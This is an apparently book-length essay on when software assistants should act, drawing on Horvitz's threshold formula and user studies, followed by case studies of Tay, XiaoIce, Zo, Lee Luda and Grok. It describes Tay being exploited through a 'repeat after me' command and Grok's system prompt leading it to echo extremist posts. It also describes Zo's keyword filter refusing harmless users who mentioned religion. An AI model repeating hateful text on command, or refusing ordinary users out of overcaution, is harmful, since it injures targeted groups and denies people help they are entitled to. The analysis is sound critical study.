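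Maes argued for software agents, programs that learn a person's interests and act on them without waiting for a command. One of her laboratory's agents, Letizia, looked ahead from the web page someone was reading and pointed out linked pages on that person's favorite subjects. Maes thought people would have to delegate because the web was vast and always changing, many new users had no training, and everyone had more to keep track of. Her strongest argument was that people don't want to do some jobs no matter how good the interface is, just as she would not repair her own car even if its engine had a perfect interface.

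Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the title of their debate implies. Maes said that agents needed to work alongside good direct manipulation and that the most successful agents had no visible character. Shneiderman accepted hidden automatic adjustments, like those in a car engine, as long as the driver could still predict what the car would do.

An audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems. Maes replied that she had deliberately chosen tasks in which mistakes do little harm, such as recommending a web page. Her answer is central to the dispute because whether an agent is worth having depends on how often it guesses wrong and how much harm each wrong guess does, and both vary from task to task.

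After the debate, Shneiderman found an example in his own autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat had used it to photograph the debate, and almost all his pictures came out blurred because he didn't know that it focused on whatever was in the center of the frame.

### A threshold for acting

In the 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz began from this debate and tried to combine the two approaches. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can take the next step.

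His analysis starts with *p*, the probability that the user wants a particular kind of help, given the evidence the software has. The software can act or do nothing, and the user either wants the help or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Horvitz assigned each outcome a utility, a measure of its value to the user on a scale from 0 to 1. The utilities in this example are invented:

| | User wants help | User does not want help |
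|---|---|---|
| Software acts | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Software does nothing | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The expected utility (EU) of each choice is the average of its two utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(nothing) = *p* × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(nothing, unwanted)

Let *b* be the gain from acting when the user wants help, which is u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted). Let *c* be the loss from acting when the user doesn't want it, which is u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Then

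EU(act) − EU(nothing) = *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*.

At the threshold probability *p*\*, acting and doing nothing are equally good, so *p*\* × *b* = (1 − *p*\*) × *c*. Solving for *p*\* gives

*p*\* = *c* / (*c* + *b*).

In the example *b* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.6, so the software should act only if the user is more than 60 percent likely to want help. If 30 percent of users want a certain tip, the software should stay silent, because showing the tip has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, while not showing it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.74.

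A designer can make the tip worthwhile by improving the assistant's guesses or by making an unwanted tip less of a nuisance. If that nuisance, *c*, falls from 0.6 to 0.17, the threshold drops to about 30 percent and the same tip breaks even. Microsoft did the reverse when it moved Word's letter tip from a yellow bar to an animated paperclip, which raised *c* without making anyone more likely to want help with a letter.

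Horvitz pointed out that the utilities change with the situation. An unwanted window does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task and less on a large screen, where it covers less of the work. Failing to help may do more harm when the user is in a hurry. A program with one fixed threshold will therefore interrupt too often in some situations and not often enough in others.

### Asking first

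Software can also ask users what they want. A question usually annoys people less than an unwanted action, but it is less useful than doing the right thing immediately. In the example, suppose that asking has a utility of 0.9 if the user wants help and 0.7 if not. Comparing asking with doing nothing, and then acting with asking, gives two thresholds:

- between doing nothing and asking: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25
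- between asking and acting: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83

The software should stay silent below 25 percent, act above 83 percent and ask in between. At 30 percent, asking is only slightly better than staying silent, with an expected utility of 0.76 against 0.74.

If the question is slightly more annoying because it comes in a box that the user has to close, its utility when unwanted might be 0.6 instead of 0.7. The lower threshold then rises to 40 percent, and silence is again the better choice. The paperclip's offer to help with a letter was this kind of question, so asking permission doesn't by itself make an interruption acceptable.

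### LookOut

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a prototype that added scheduling help to Microsoft's email program, Outlook. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely the reader was to want to check the calendar or make an appointment. Depending on the estimate, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the reader wanted one, or did nothing.

The estimate came from a support vector machine, a program that learns from labeled examples to separate two groups, here by features of the text. Horvitz's team trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

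An even split like this can inflate the estimates. Suppose only one message in ten in a real inbox concerns a meeting. If the classifier's probabilities reflect the even mix it learned from, a message it rates at 60 percent has about a 14 percent chance of concerning a meeting. Horvitz doesn't describe a correction for this, but LookOut kept learning from its owner. If the owner opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as another relevant example.

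LookOut also tried to do less when it was uncertain. It could work out that "tomorrow" in a message sent yesterday meant today. If it couldn't identify a day and time, it showed the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. A roughly correct calendar page still saves some work, and the user has nothing to undo.

The team also studied when to offer help. They recorded how long several people spent on a message before calling up the scheduling service. People took longer over longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut used the length of the message to set how long it waited before offering help.

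In one of LookOut's modes, an animated character asked its questions aloud and understood replies such as "sure" and "go away". If nobody answered, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when the user was more likely to want help, or when it heard a thoughtful "hmm". Horvitz wanted it to behave like a courteous butler. Users could set the two thresholds themselves, or choose a manual mode in which LookOut did nothing until they clicked its icon.

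Software for another task may need to treat silence in the opposite way. *AI as Design Material*, Mutlu's slides for a university course that still teaches Horvitz's framework, discusses fall detection on the Apple Watch. The watch asks whether the wearer is OK and calls emergency services if there is no answer within 60 seconds. Someone who ignores a question about a meeting is probably busy, but someone who doesn't answer after a hard fall may be unconscious. Mutlu describes the watch's threshold for calling as high, but Horvitz's formula gives a low one, because saving a life matters far more than avoiding the embarrassment of a needless call. Many false alarms are therefore acceptable, and the watch's question lets people who are unhurt cancel most of them.

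Horvitz gave no figures on how often LookOut guessed correctly or whether people liked it. LookOut was a research prototype and, according to Mutlu, never shipped. But Horvitz demonstrated it in a widely broadcast 1998 television commercial, which Microsoft includes on its web page for *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Viewers couldn't try LookOut on their own email, much as newspaper readers in 1954 couldn't try the Georgetown translator.

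### Twelve principles

Horvitz surrounded the formula with twelve principles of design. Mutlu groups them under four questions for designers:

| Question | Horvitz's principles, in brief |
|---|---|
| Is it worth acting? | Automate only what is clearly better than doing the job by hand; weigh costs, benefits and uncertainty |
| Does the software have enough information? | Allow for uncertainty about the user's goals; ask when that would settle something important; do less when unsure |
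| Is this the right moment? | Consider what the user is paying attention to; keep wrong guesses cheap; behave politely |
| Is the user in control? | Make the service easy to start and stop; let the user refine the results; remember recent exchanges; keep learning from the user |

The grouping is convenient for teaching, but some principles belong to more than one group. Limiting the harm from wrong guesses, for example, lowers *c*, so it also affects whether acting is worthwhile at all.

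Horvitz's paper is about interface agents in general. It doesn't discuss the Office Assistant, and its principles are not a list of that product's faults. He thought interface agents guessed badly at users' goals, ignored the benefits and drawbacks of acting, acted at the wrong times and gave users too few chances to guide them. He also warned against building complex reasoning machinery to patch a fundamentally bad design.

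### The guidelines of 2019

Twenty years later, in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld et al., 2019), a Microsoft team that included Horvitz tried to condense the accumulated advice into a checklist. They gathered 168 recommendations from industry guidelines and products, public articles and academic papers. They sorted these into 35 concepts and discarded those too vague to design for ("build trust"), too specific or not particular to AI. Eleven team members then tried out the remaining 20 on 13 products. They merged, split and dropped guidelines until they had 18.

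Next, 49 people who worked in or studied interface design looked for examples in 20 popular products, including navigation apps, voice assistants and email filters. Each person examined one product and noted where it applied or violated each guideline. After cleaning the data, the team had 785 responses:

| Judgment | Number |
|---|---|
| The product applies the guideline | 313 |
| The product violates the guideline | 277 |
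| In between | 89 |
| The guideline does not apply | 106 |

The team reworded nine guidelines that people had found confusing, and a panel of 11 experts preferred the new wording for eight of them.

The final list is ordered by the stages of using a product. At the start, the product should make clear what it can do and how well. During use, it should act at suitable moments and show relevant information. When it is wrong, people should be able to dismiss or correct it easily and find out why it acted as it did. Over time, it should learn from them but change cautiously.

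This procedure tested whether designers could understand the guidelines and recognize them in products, not whether following them makes a product better. Of the applications and violations that participants identified, 47 percent were violations, even though the team had chosen market leaders. A product can evidently break many of these rules and remain popular. Participants found more violations than applications of both the guideline on making clear how well a system works and the one on explaining its behavior.

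Eight of the 18 guidelines correspond to Horvitz's principles. The team left out his principle of weighing costs, benefits and uncertainty, which is the basis of the threshold, because they wanted rules that an evaluator could check by looking at an interface. Engineers build that weighing into the model behind the interface. The guideline on timing was among those that participants most often called irrelevant, usually because the product they were examining acted only on request.

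The checklist is therefore more useful for making an interruption tolerable than for deciding whether to interrupt. A team could follow it and build an assistant that is polite and easy to dismiss without estimating how many of its offers people want. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a web page for product teams, still includes all 18 guidelines, along with a workbook and a library of examples.

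### False alarms can be the better error

The lesson of the paperclip's history seems to be that assistants should interrupt less, and many designers believed that users mind false alarms more than missed cases. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, expected to confirm this. They built an imitation of Outlook with an assistant that highlighted meeting requests in emails. Clicking a highlight opened a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar.

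In a preliminary test, people expected the assistant to be right about 75 percent of the time. The researchers made it right only half the time so that it would disappoint them. They recruited 400 people to deal with 20 emails each and analyzed the results of the 325 who passed an attention check. Some used an eager version that raised many false alarms, and others used a cautious version that missed many requests:

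| | Eager version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Missed cases | 2 | 8 |
| Acceptance before use (scale of 1 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.68 |
| Acceptance after use | 5.65 | 5.12 |

People preferred the eager version and rated it about 13 percentage points more accurate, although both versions made ten errors. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the effort needed to recover from each kind of error explains this. A user can ignore a wrong highlight in a moment, but after a missed request they have to read the message carefully and type in the date and time. In Horvitz's terms, *c* was small and *b* was large, so the threshold was low.

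The comparison was somewhat unfair to the cautious version. Both versions highlighted five requests correctly, but the cautious one's users had 13 requests to handle, eight of them without help, while the eager one's users had seven, two of them without help. This extra work may explain some of the difference in ratings. Even so, people who saw eight false alarms in 20 emails accepted the assistant almost as readily afterwards as before, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule against false alarms.

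The same researchers tested whether preparing people for errors makes the errors easier to accept. Before the task, some participants saw a gauge that put the assistant's accuracy at 50 percent. Others saw examples of how it judged sentences, or got a slider that ran from fewer detections to more. An earlier experiment with 116 people had shown that each aid worked as intended. The gauge lowered expectations, the examples made people feel they understood the assistant, and the slider made them feel more in control of it.

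These aids raised acceptance of the cautious version from 4.56 to 5.23, and the slider had the clearest effect. They made no reliable difference with the eager version. Only 23 people used the cautious version without any aid, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The slider's success is a little uncomfortable because the researchers had fixed each group's pattern of errors in advance. The slider therefore seems to have helped by making people feel in control, not by improving their results. The gauge was more straightforward because it showed a true figure. If users' expectations help determine whether a release is premature, an accurate number on the first screen can make it less so without reducing errors. Participants spent only about 15 seconds on average looking at these aids.

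The participants were paid volunteers who used a simple tool for less than six minutes on average. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend favoring false alarms only in tools that leave the final decision to the user and whose mistaken suggestions take little effort to ignore. The paperclip's tips left the decision to the user, but people had to dismiss them.

### The rules and today's assistants

Language models can infer much more from a document or code than 1990s software could, and companies are again building assistants that volunteer help. Much of the research on these assistants involves programmers.

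Programmers already put up with many unwanted suggestions. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a study in which they rejected about 70 percent of the suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as they type. If they wanted the other 30 percent, Copilot's success rate was no better than that of the tip in the invented example, which was not worth showing. But a programmer can reject a completion by continuing to type. At a 30 percent success rate, a suggestion is worth making as long as the harm from an unwanted one is less than 43 percent of the benefit from a wanted one.

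The paper, which draws on 66,329 records of programmers' decisions, proposes predicting which suggestions they will reject and withholding those. That would reduce false alarms but make missed cases harder to detect, because no record shows whether a programmer would have accepted a withheld suggestion. A tool could start withholding too many suggestions without its makers noticing, unless they occasionally showed a few that it would normally withhold.

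The importance of timing shows up clearly in real work. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, added an assistant to a commercial code editor made by JetBrains, where some of them work. Fifteen professional programmers used it on their own projects over five working days. The assistant offered to improve their code at three kinds of moments:

| When the offer came | Offers | Accepted the offer | Dismissed it |
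|---|---|---|---|
| After the programmer saved a finished set of changes (a "commit") | 155 | 52% | Not reported separately |
| After an unclear request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the programmer rejected an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Someone who has just rejected an AI's edit still has a problem to solve, but may not want help from the software that has just failed. One participant compared offers of help at this point to advertising. After a commit, people had finished a piece of work and were ready to review it. The result supports Horvitz's principle of considering the user's attention, and shows that a simple rule such as "help people who are stuck" can't replace it.

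Programmers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to a suggestion when the assistant started the exchange, and 101 seconds when they started it themselves. People probably ask about their harder problems, so the difference may not mean that unrequested help is easier to understand. Only 27 percent of the participants called the suggestions reliable.

An assistant also disrupts people less when they can see what it is doing. Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, had 18 people program with three versions of an assistant. The first answered only when asked. The second also volunteered messages and changed the code itself, which made people more efficient but disrupted their work and left them unsure what it was doing. The third did the same but reduced the disruption by showing the AI's position in the document with its own cursor and attaching conversations to particular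 lines of code.

An on-screen presence can be useful when it conveys information. The cursor showed people where the AI was working, whereas the paperclip's blinking and tapping showed little of what the software was doing. Some participants still worried that they no longer understood their own code and would struggle to maintain it. Shneiderman's concern about responsibility has held up better than his doubts about agents.

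Horvitz let users set LookOut's utilities and thresholds themselves, assuming they knew what they wanted. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, give some reason to doubt this. They showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help draft. The emails varied in urgency, effort, the importance of the other person and whether they were routine. Across 750 choices, effort had the strongest influence and urgency had no overall effect. Yet when people ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first.

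Lai and colleagues overstate this by calling it a complete inversion. People ranked urgency and effort almost equally, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18 on a scale where 1 is most important. The practical difference was also small. A rule based on people's stated rankings predicted 57.7 percent of their choices, one that weighted all four factors equally predicted 58.9 percent, and one based on their actual choices predicted 61.3 percent, all of which are poor results. The study also used hypothetical emails rather than interruptions during real work.

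The study casts doubt on one of Horvitz's examples, that help becomes more valuable when the user is in a hurry. The participants believed this, but their choices didn't reflect it. A slider from "bother me less" to "bother me more" may be safer than asking people for their reasons, because they can adjust it by experience without knowing what drives their preferences.

### What the formula leaves out

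The formula treats each interruption as a separate decision, but the tenth unwanted tip of the day is more annoying than the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tip has a *b* of 0.4 and that 30 percent of users want it. The tip is worth showing if *c* is below about 0.17. If *c* starts at 0.1 and grows by 0.05 with each false alarm, the tip is no longer worth showing after the second false alarm. A designer who measures *c* on first-time users will therefore set the threshold too low. Microsoft may have done this when it tested the paperclip in short laboratory sessions.

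People may also switch an assistant off and lose all the good advice it would have given them later. If each unwanted tip leads one user in fifty to do this, and the lost advice is worth 10 on the same scale as *b* and *c*, this risk alone adds 0.2 to the expected loss from a false alarm. That would be enough to rule out the tip in the example from the start.

The field study of programmers shows how hard this effect is to measure. Kuo and colleagues found that people's reactions to the offers stayed steady over the five days and concluded that repetition had not made the offers less useful. But the number of active users fell from 18 to 8 in that time. If the most irritated people left early, the rates among those who stayed could remain steady even as users overall grew tired of the assistant. Some may have left for unrelated reasons, such as finishing the study or having other work to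 do.

The utilities are mostly guesses. Horvitz doesn't report how he chose LookOut's default values, and none of the recent studies measures *b* and *c* directly, though their data allow a rough check. If accepting an offer shows that the user wanted it, an offer after a commit is worthwhile unless an unwanted one does more than 1.08 times as much harm as a wanted one does good. For an offer after a rejected edit, the limit is 0.45 times. But people also accept offers out of curiosity, and some who wanted help may have been too busy to respond.

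The result also depends on whose utilities go into the calculation. Horvitz meant the user's, but a company may count every accepted offer as a success because it increases use of the company's product. The formula also leaves out harm to other companies. Georgia Tech's participants distrusted a new assistant because they remembered the paperclip, so its designers suffered from false alarms that Microsoft had caused.

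## Microsoft's Tay and systems that learn from the public

Many of the people who wrote to Microsoft's chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 wanted it to embarrass the company, and other users could see its replies. Horvitz's formula for offering help, by contrast, assumes that users want the software to work.

### What Microsoft launched

Microsoft released Tay on March 23, 2016, on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The bot had the persona of an American girl of about 19. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that it could tell jokes, share horoscopes, play Two Truths and a Lie and comment on selfies, and that its training material included banter by improvisational comedians.

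Microsoft presented Tay as research on "conversational understanding". In its announcement, quoted in Ftrain's *Tay, This Week’s It Bot*, the company promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Most later explanations of the failure started from this idea that Tay would learn from the public.

### Why XiaoIce made the launch look safe

Microsoft had been running a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China since May 2014. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee wrote that some 40 million people used XiaoIce, which had made the company wonder whether such a bot would be "just as captivating" in a very different culture. XiaoIce was good evidence that people would enjoy talking to a chatbot, but much weaker evidence about what hostile users would do to one.

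XiaoIce also learns from the public, but it filters what it learns. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes its database of messages paired with replies, taken from the internet and from its own conversations. When a user writes to it, the program retrieves up to 400 possible replies from this database. It adds others from a neural network and from a collection of quotations and lectures, then ranks them all and sends one. By 2018, 70 percent of its replies came from its own past conversations.

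Before a pair enters the database, software removes personal information and inappropriate content and checks whether the reply fits XiaoIce's persona, a sympathetic 18-year-old girl. A hostile user's sentence therefore has to pass a filter before XiaoIce can repeat it to anyone else. Zhou and colleagues described the system two years after Tay, so it is unclear how much of this filtering existed in 2016 or how much Microsoft carried over to Tay.

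Reporters found in November 2016 that XiaoIce dodged questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and Donald Trump. In one reply, it said the user would only take a screenshot of the answer. Microsoft confirmed to Lui (2016), in *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*, that it filtered "a range of topics" but would not list them.

Liu reports in *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’* that Tencent later removed XiaoIce from its messaging app QQ after the chatbot gave politically unwelcome answers.

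Neff and Nagy point out that XiaoIce's social networks were also less public than Twitter. If a bot says something vile in a private chat, one person sees it, and that person may have provoked it. On Twitter, the same reply appears under the bot's name, where anyone can read and copy it.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Exploring Possibility Space's *This happened* (2016), a blog post by someone with software development experience, reconstructs the day from public posts. At 11:00, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for provocation, started a thread about Tay. For nearly six hours they goaded it more or less at random. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and instructions appeared on 4chan five minutes later.

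Over the day, Tay's account posted praise of Hitler, Holocaust denial, conspiracy theories, and abuse of women and ethnic minorities. One tweet insulted the game developer Zoë Quinn, who was already the target of a long harassment campaign. Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after its first message.

On March 25 Lee wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malicious users. Tay was back online five days later. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*, describes how the bot got caught in a loop and tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft made the account private and said it had put Tay online by accident during testing.

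The second episode, in which trolls played no part, suggests that Microsoft had poor control over what its test software could publish. That fault is less interesting than corrupted AI but easier to prevent.

### Did Tay learn racism from Twitter?

There is strong evidence that Tay repeated people's words, but little evidence that it learned from them. The popular account is still that Tay learned racism from the people who talked to it. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* stated that Tay absorbed hate speech until she began to produce it "on her own". IEEE Spectrum gave a similar explanation in a 2019 article, which is copied in the AI Incident Database.

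The Verge searched Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told the chatbot to repeat, according to a report preserved in the AI Incident Database. In one exchange reported by BuzzFeed News, a user tried to get Tay to make an antisemitic remark, and Tay replied that it didn't comment on such matters. When the user told it to repeat the remark, it did. Tay apparently had some protection against composing such remarks that didn't apply when it repeated a user's words.

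Users similarly exploited Tay's ability to circle a face in a photograph and add a caption, by sending it pictures of Hitler. Neither trick required Tay to have learned anything from earlier messages.

Nobody outside Microsoft knows why the repeat command was there. BuzzFeed News calls it a game. The blogger at Exploring Possibility Space suspects that programmers used it for testing and forgot to remove it, but admits having no access to Tay's code. Older chatbots had the same command, so Microsoft may have included it on purpose.

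To show that Tay learned its racism, someone would have to find a phrase that users had taught it and that it later used with a person who hadn't asked for it. A blogger claimed that repeated phrases had entered Tay's vocabulary, then looked for examples, found none and withdrew the claim the same day.

Tay also made offensive remarks that no one had told it to repeat. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it produced a garbled sentence connecting him with Hitler. A reporter for MIT Technology Review, who had only teased Tay about its taste in music, got a crude remark about sexual violence. These replies show that copying can't be the whole explanation, but they don't show that Tay picked up the words after its launch. Microsoft had built it partly from "relevant public data", and a program trained on text from the internet may connect Hitler with unrelated subjects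 before any user writes to it.

Chatbots can learn in this way. The blog post quotes another developer whose chatbot became "casually racist" within a day or two. The developer read the logs and traced the change to one hostile user. Microsoft has never published Tay's logs, so outsiders can't run the same check.

A commenter on the post who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay said it was "NOT AI" but a kind of search engine, and complained that AI was getting the blame. The claim is anonymous, but it is consistent with XiaoIce's method of looking up old replies. If it is true, the public argument about what Tay had "learned" was based partly on Microsoft's own advertising.

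### The missing filters

Reports about Tay's filters seem to conflict. In *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016), Ingram wrote that Microsoft had apparently not blocked racist labels or common swear words. But sources at the company told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity, and Lee wrote of "a lot of filtering". Tay also had a prepared response about Gamergate, the harassment campaign that had targeted Quinn.

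Most of this can be true at once. A filter for swear words will miss a politely worded denial of the Holocaust, and a prepared answer about one controversy won't cover the next. If the repeat command skipped the filters, as the example in BuzzFeed News suggests, even good filters would not have caught what users told Tay to repeat.

The AI expert Azeem Azhar, whom Ingram quotes, suggested blocking certain terms, narrowing the range of replies or having people check Tay's messages for the first few days. A rough calculation suggests that the last option was affordable. Tay posted 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or about 100 a minute. If a moderator needed five seconds for each, eight or nine people working at any one time could have read everything before it appeared. Replies would have been slower, and moderators would have needed breaks and replacements, but the cost would have been trivial for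 a company of Microsoft's size.

### Microsoft's explanation

On March 24 Microsoft told reporters, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," and said it was making adjustments. In another statement that day, it blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Lee apologized on March 25 and took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack. He said the attack had exploited "a vulnerability" but didn't say what it was.

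The first statement supports the popular account that Tay learned its racism, while Lee's wording better fits the repeat command. Lee also said more generally that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", which readers could take as confirmation of the popular account. Microsoft never clearly separated the two explanations.

Lee wrote that Microsoft had run extensive user studies with diverse groups and had stress-tested Tay to make talking to it a positive experience. These tests could easily have missed the problem even if people used the repeat command. A friendly tester who told Tay to repeat "I love pizza" would see the feature working as intended, and wouldn't notice that it let strangers write Microsoft's tweets unless they were trying to cause a scandal.

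### Should the developers have foreseen it?

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that Microsoft's ignorance was no excuse. They had warned in 2008 that the makers of learning software, which changes its own program in response to its interactions, share responsibility for what it does later. They argue, roughly, that developers of ordinary software can test a fixed program and trace an error to its code, but learning software keeps changing after release, so no test can cover everything it will become. Because its developers know this in advance, they should expect behavior they can't predict and limit the harm before the public uses the system.

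From this they derive four demands:

- a controlled environment for the early stages of learning, with volunteers
- better regulation, including something like the review boards that approve university experiments on people
- openness about what developers don't know about their system
- more testing, more filtering and longer delays before release than ordinary software gets

They also consider the defense that Microsoft shut Tay down quickly, but reply that it isn't clear whether the company was watching closely or reacted only when Twitter users complained. If people had checked Tay's messages before it posted them, the attackers would have had no audience and might have concluded that Tay was immune to their attacks.

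The argument is a sound warning about learning software, but Tay is a weaker example than Miller and colleagues assume. A bot that copies text on command is predictable. If that command produced the worst tweets, Microsoft could have found the fault by ordinary testing, and the difficulty of understanding neural networks had little to do with it. In that case, the company's failure to foresee the abuse is harder to excuse.

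Tay also had a recent precedent. In 2015 Coca-Cola ran a bot that turned messages from the public into cheerful posts, and the media company Gawker got it to publish passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Anyone who knew of this had reason to ask what Tay would repeat. Research cited by Neff and Nagy, going back to 2001, had also found that people are often rude to chatbots and try to dominate them. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the AI researcher Bryson (2016) wrote that Microsoft "certainly should have known better" because the state of the art was already higher, though she credited it with owning the mistake.

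Lee's best defense was that nobody can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public. He was probably right about misuse in general, but Microsoft could easily have tested for this one without exposing Tay to 200,000 followers.

### Whom people blamed

Neff and Nagy studied how Twitter users talked about Tay. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay's behavior or personality, posted by different people between March 23 and April 6, 2016. They read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and then compared their separate impressions.

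Neff and Nagy found two broad reactions to Tay. Some people saw it as a victim. They thought it reflected society, and blamed Twitter, millennials or human nature. Others saw it as a threat and compared it to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy conclude that neither people nor software acted alone. They use the term "symbiotic agency" for behavior that comes from both, and argue that people's beliefs about what a bot is also affect what they do with it.

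The second reaction is relevant to the reputation of AI because people who mention Skynet are talking about AI in general, not just one Microsoft product. But Neff and Nagy don't report how many tweets fell into each group. They studied people who had chosen to comment in public, and had no record of what those people thought of AI before Tay. Their study shows that some people generalized from Tay to AI, but not how common this was or whether Tay changed their opinion of AI.

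Newspapers mostly blamed the users. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019), in *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, analyzed 56 news stories from Spanish, British and American outlets, with three people coding the articles:

| Question | Answer in the news stories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible? | Twitter users | 40% |
| | Microsoft | 17% |
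| What caused it? | An organized attack | About a third |
| | The interaction between people and the software | 18% |
| | A failure of the machine-learning code | 14% |
| Who or what was harmed? | Tay itself | 33% |
| | Women and the ethnic and religious groups it insulted | 12% |
| | AI | 9% |
| | Microsoft | 5% |

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues found that reporters presented Tay as the victim almost three times as often as they did the people it had insulted. The researchers argue that the press had adopted Microsoft's version of events. A fifth of the stories repeated remarks about AI that Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, had made at its annual conference that spring.

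Reporters who agreed with Microsoft didn't necessarily copy it, since the 4chan threads were public and anyone could see that users had organized. The sample is also small, and its stated period begins in April, after the first week of coverage. Still, only about five of the 56 stories described AI as a casualty. If these stories are typical, the press gave readers more reason to think badly of Twitter than of Microsoft or AI.

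Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues argue that users are responsible for what they wrote to Tay, but that only Microsoft has to answer for what Tay published, because only Microsoft could have designed Tay differently.

### Zo and the opposite error

Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, launched on Kik in December 2016 and later on other services. Its designers had clearly tried to avoid repeating Tay's failure. When Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin tested Zo for Quartz in 2018, it refused to discuss religion or politics and reacted to certain words regardless of context. If a user mentioned being bullied for being Muslim, Zo answered that it had no interest in chatting about religion. If the user persisted, it could end the conversation.

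Tay's filters missed too many cases, while Zo's raised too many false alarms. Horvitz's formula shows how a sensible company can end up with a chatbot that behaves like Zo. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scandal harms Microsoft 1,000 times as much as annoying a user does. Refusing to answer is then worthwhile whenever the chance that a message is a trap is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. If one in 200 messages that mention Muslims is a trap, the company should refuse them all, even though 199 of every 200 refusals will go to people who meant no harm.

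The calculation includes only the company's losses. False alarms disproportionately affect the groups the filter is supposed to protect, since their members have the most ordinary reasons to use the blocked words.

Zo's filters did not catch everything. In July 2017, BuzzFeed News reported that Zo had called the Quran "very violent" in a conversation about health care. A list of forbidden words can stop a bot from responding to a subject without stopping it from raising that subject itself. Few people noticed when Microsoft closed Zo in 2019.

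### Lee Luda and other people's private messages

The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda had problems with both abusive users and faulty data. The startup Scatter Lab released it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, and it quickly attracted more than 750,000 users. Some sexually harassed it and traded methods on message boards. Others published screenshots of its messages expressing disgust at lesbians and contempt for disabled people. Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021, about three weeks after the launch.

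Scatter Lab built Luda with private chats from Science of Love, another of its apps. People had uploaded their conversations with a partner to learn how much affection the messages showed. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the company had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people to develop and run Luda. The bot chose its replies from about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, and some users saw what looked like real names and addresses. In April 2021 the commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then a little over $90,000. It held that people who had agreed to a vague clause about "new services" had not consented to this use of their messages.

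Luda and XiaoIce both reused what people had written in earlier conversations, so good filtering was crucial for both. Luda's prejudice more likely came from those conversations than from trolls like the ones who targeted Tay. A bot that selects sentences from private chats will sometimes select a prejudiced one, even if no troll has ever written to it.

The harm from Luda also reached further than Tay's. People could avoid Tay by staying off Twitter, but Luda repeated the words of some people who had never used either of Scatter Lab's products and whose partners had uploaded their conversations.

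### Grok in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Many commentators noted how closely the posts resembled Tay's. According to xAI, the fault lasted 16 hours, almost exactly as long as Tay's first appearance.

xAI apologized on July 12 and said that an update had mistakenly restored old instructions to Grok's system prompt, the text a language model receives before the user's message. These instructions told Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending people who were politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok therefore echoed extremist views when a thread contained them. xAI said it had identified the harmful lines by experiment and removed them, and that the underlying model was not at fault.

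A couple of days before the incident, xAI had added another line to Grok's published instructions, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Reporters had already noticed this line, and xAI removed it on July 8, but in its apology the company blamed the older instructions. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

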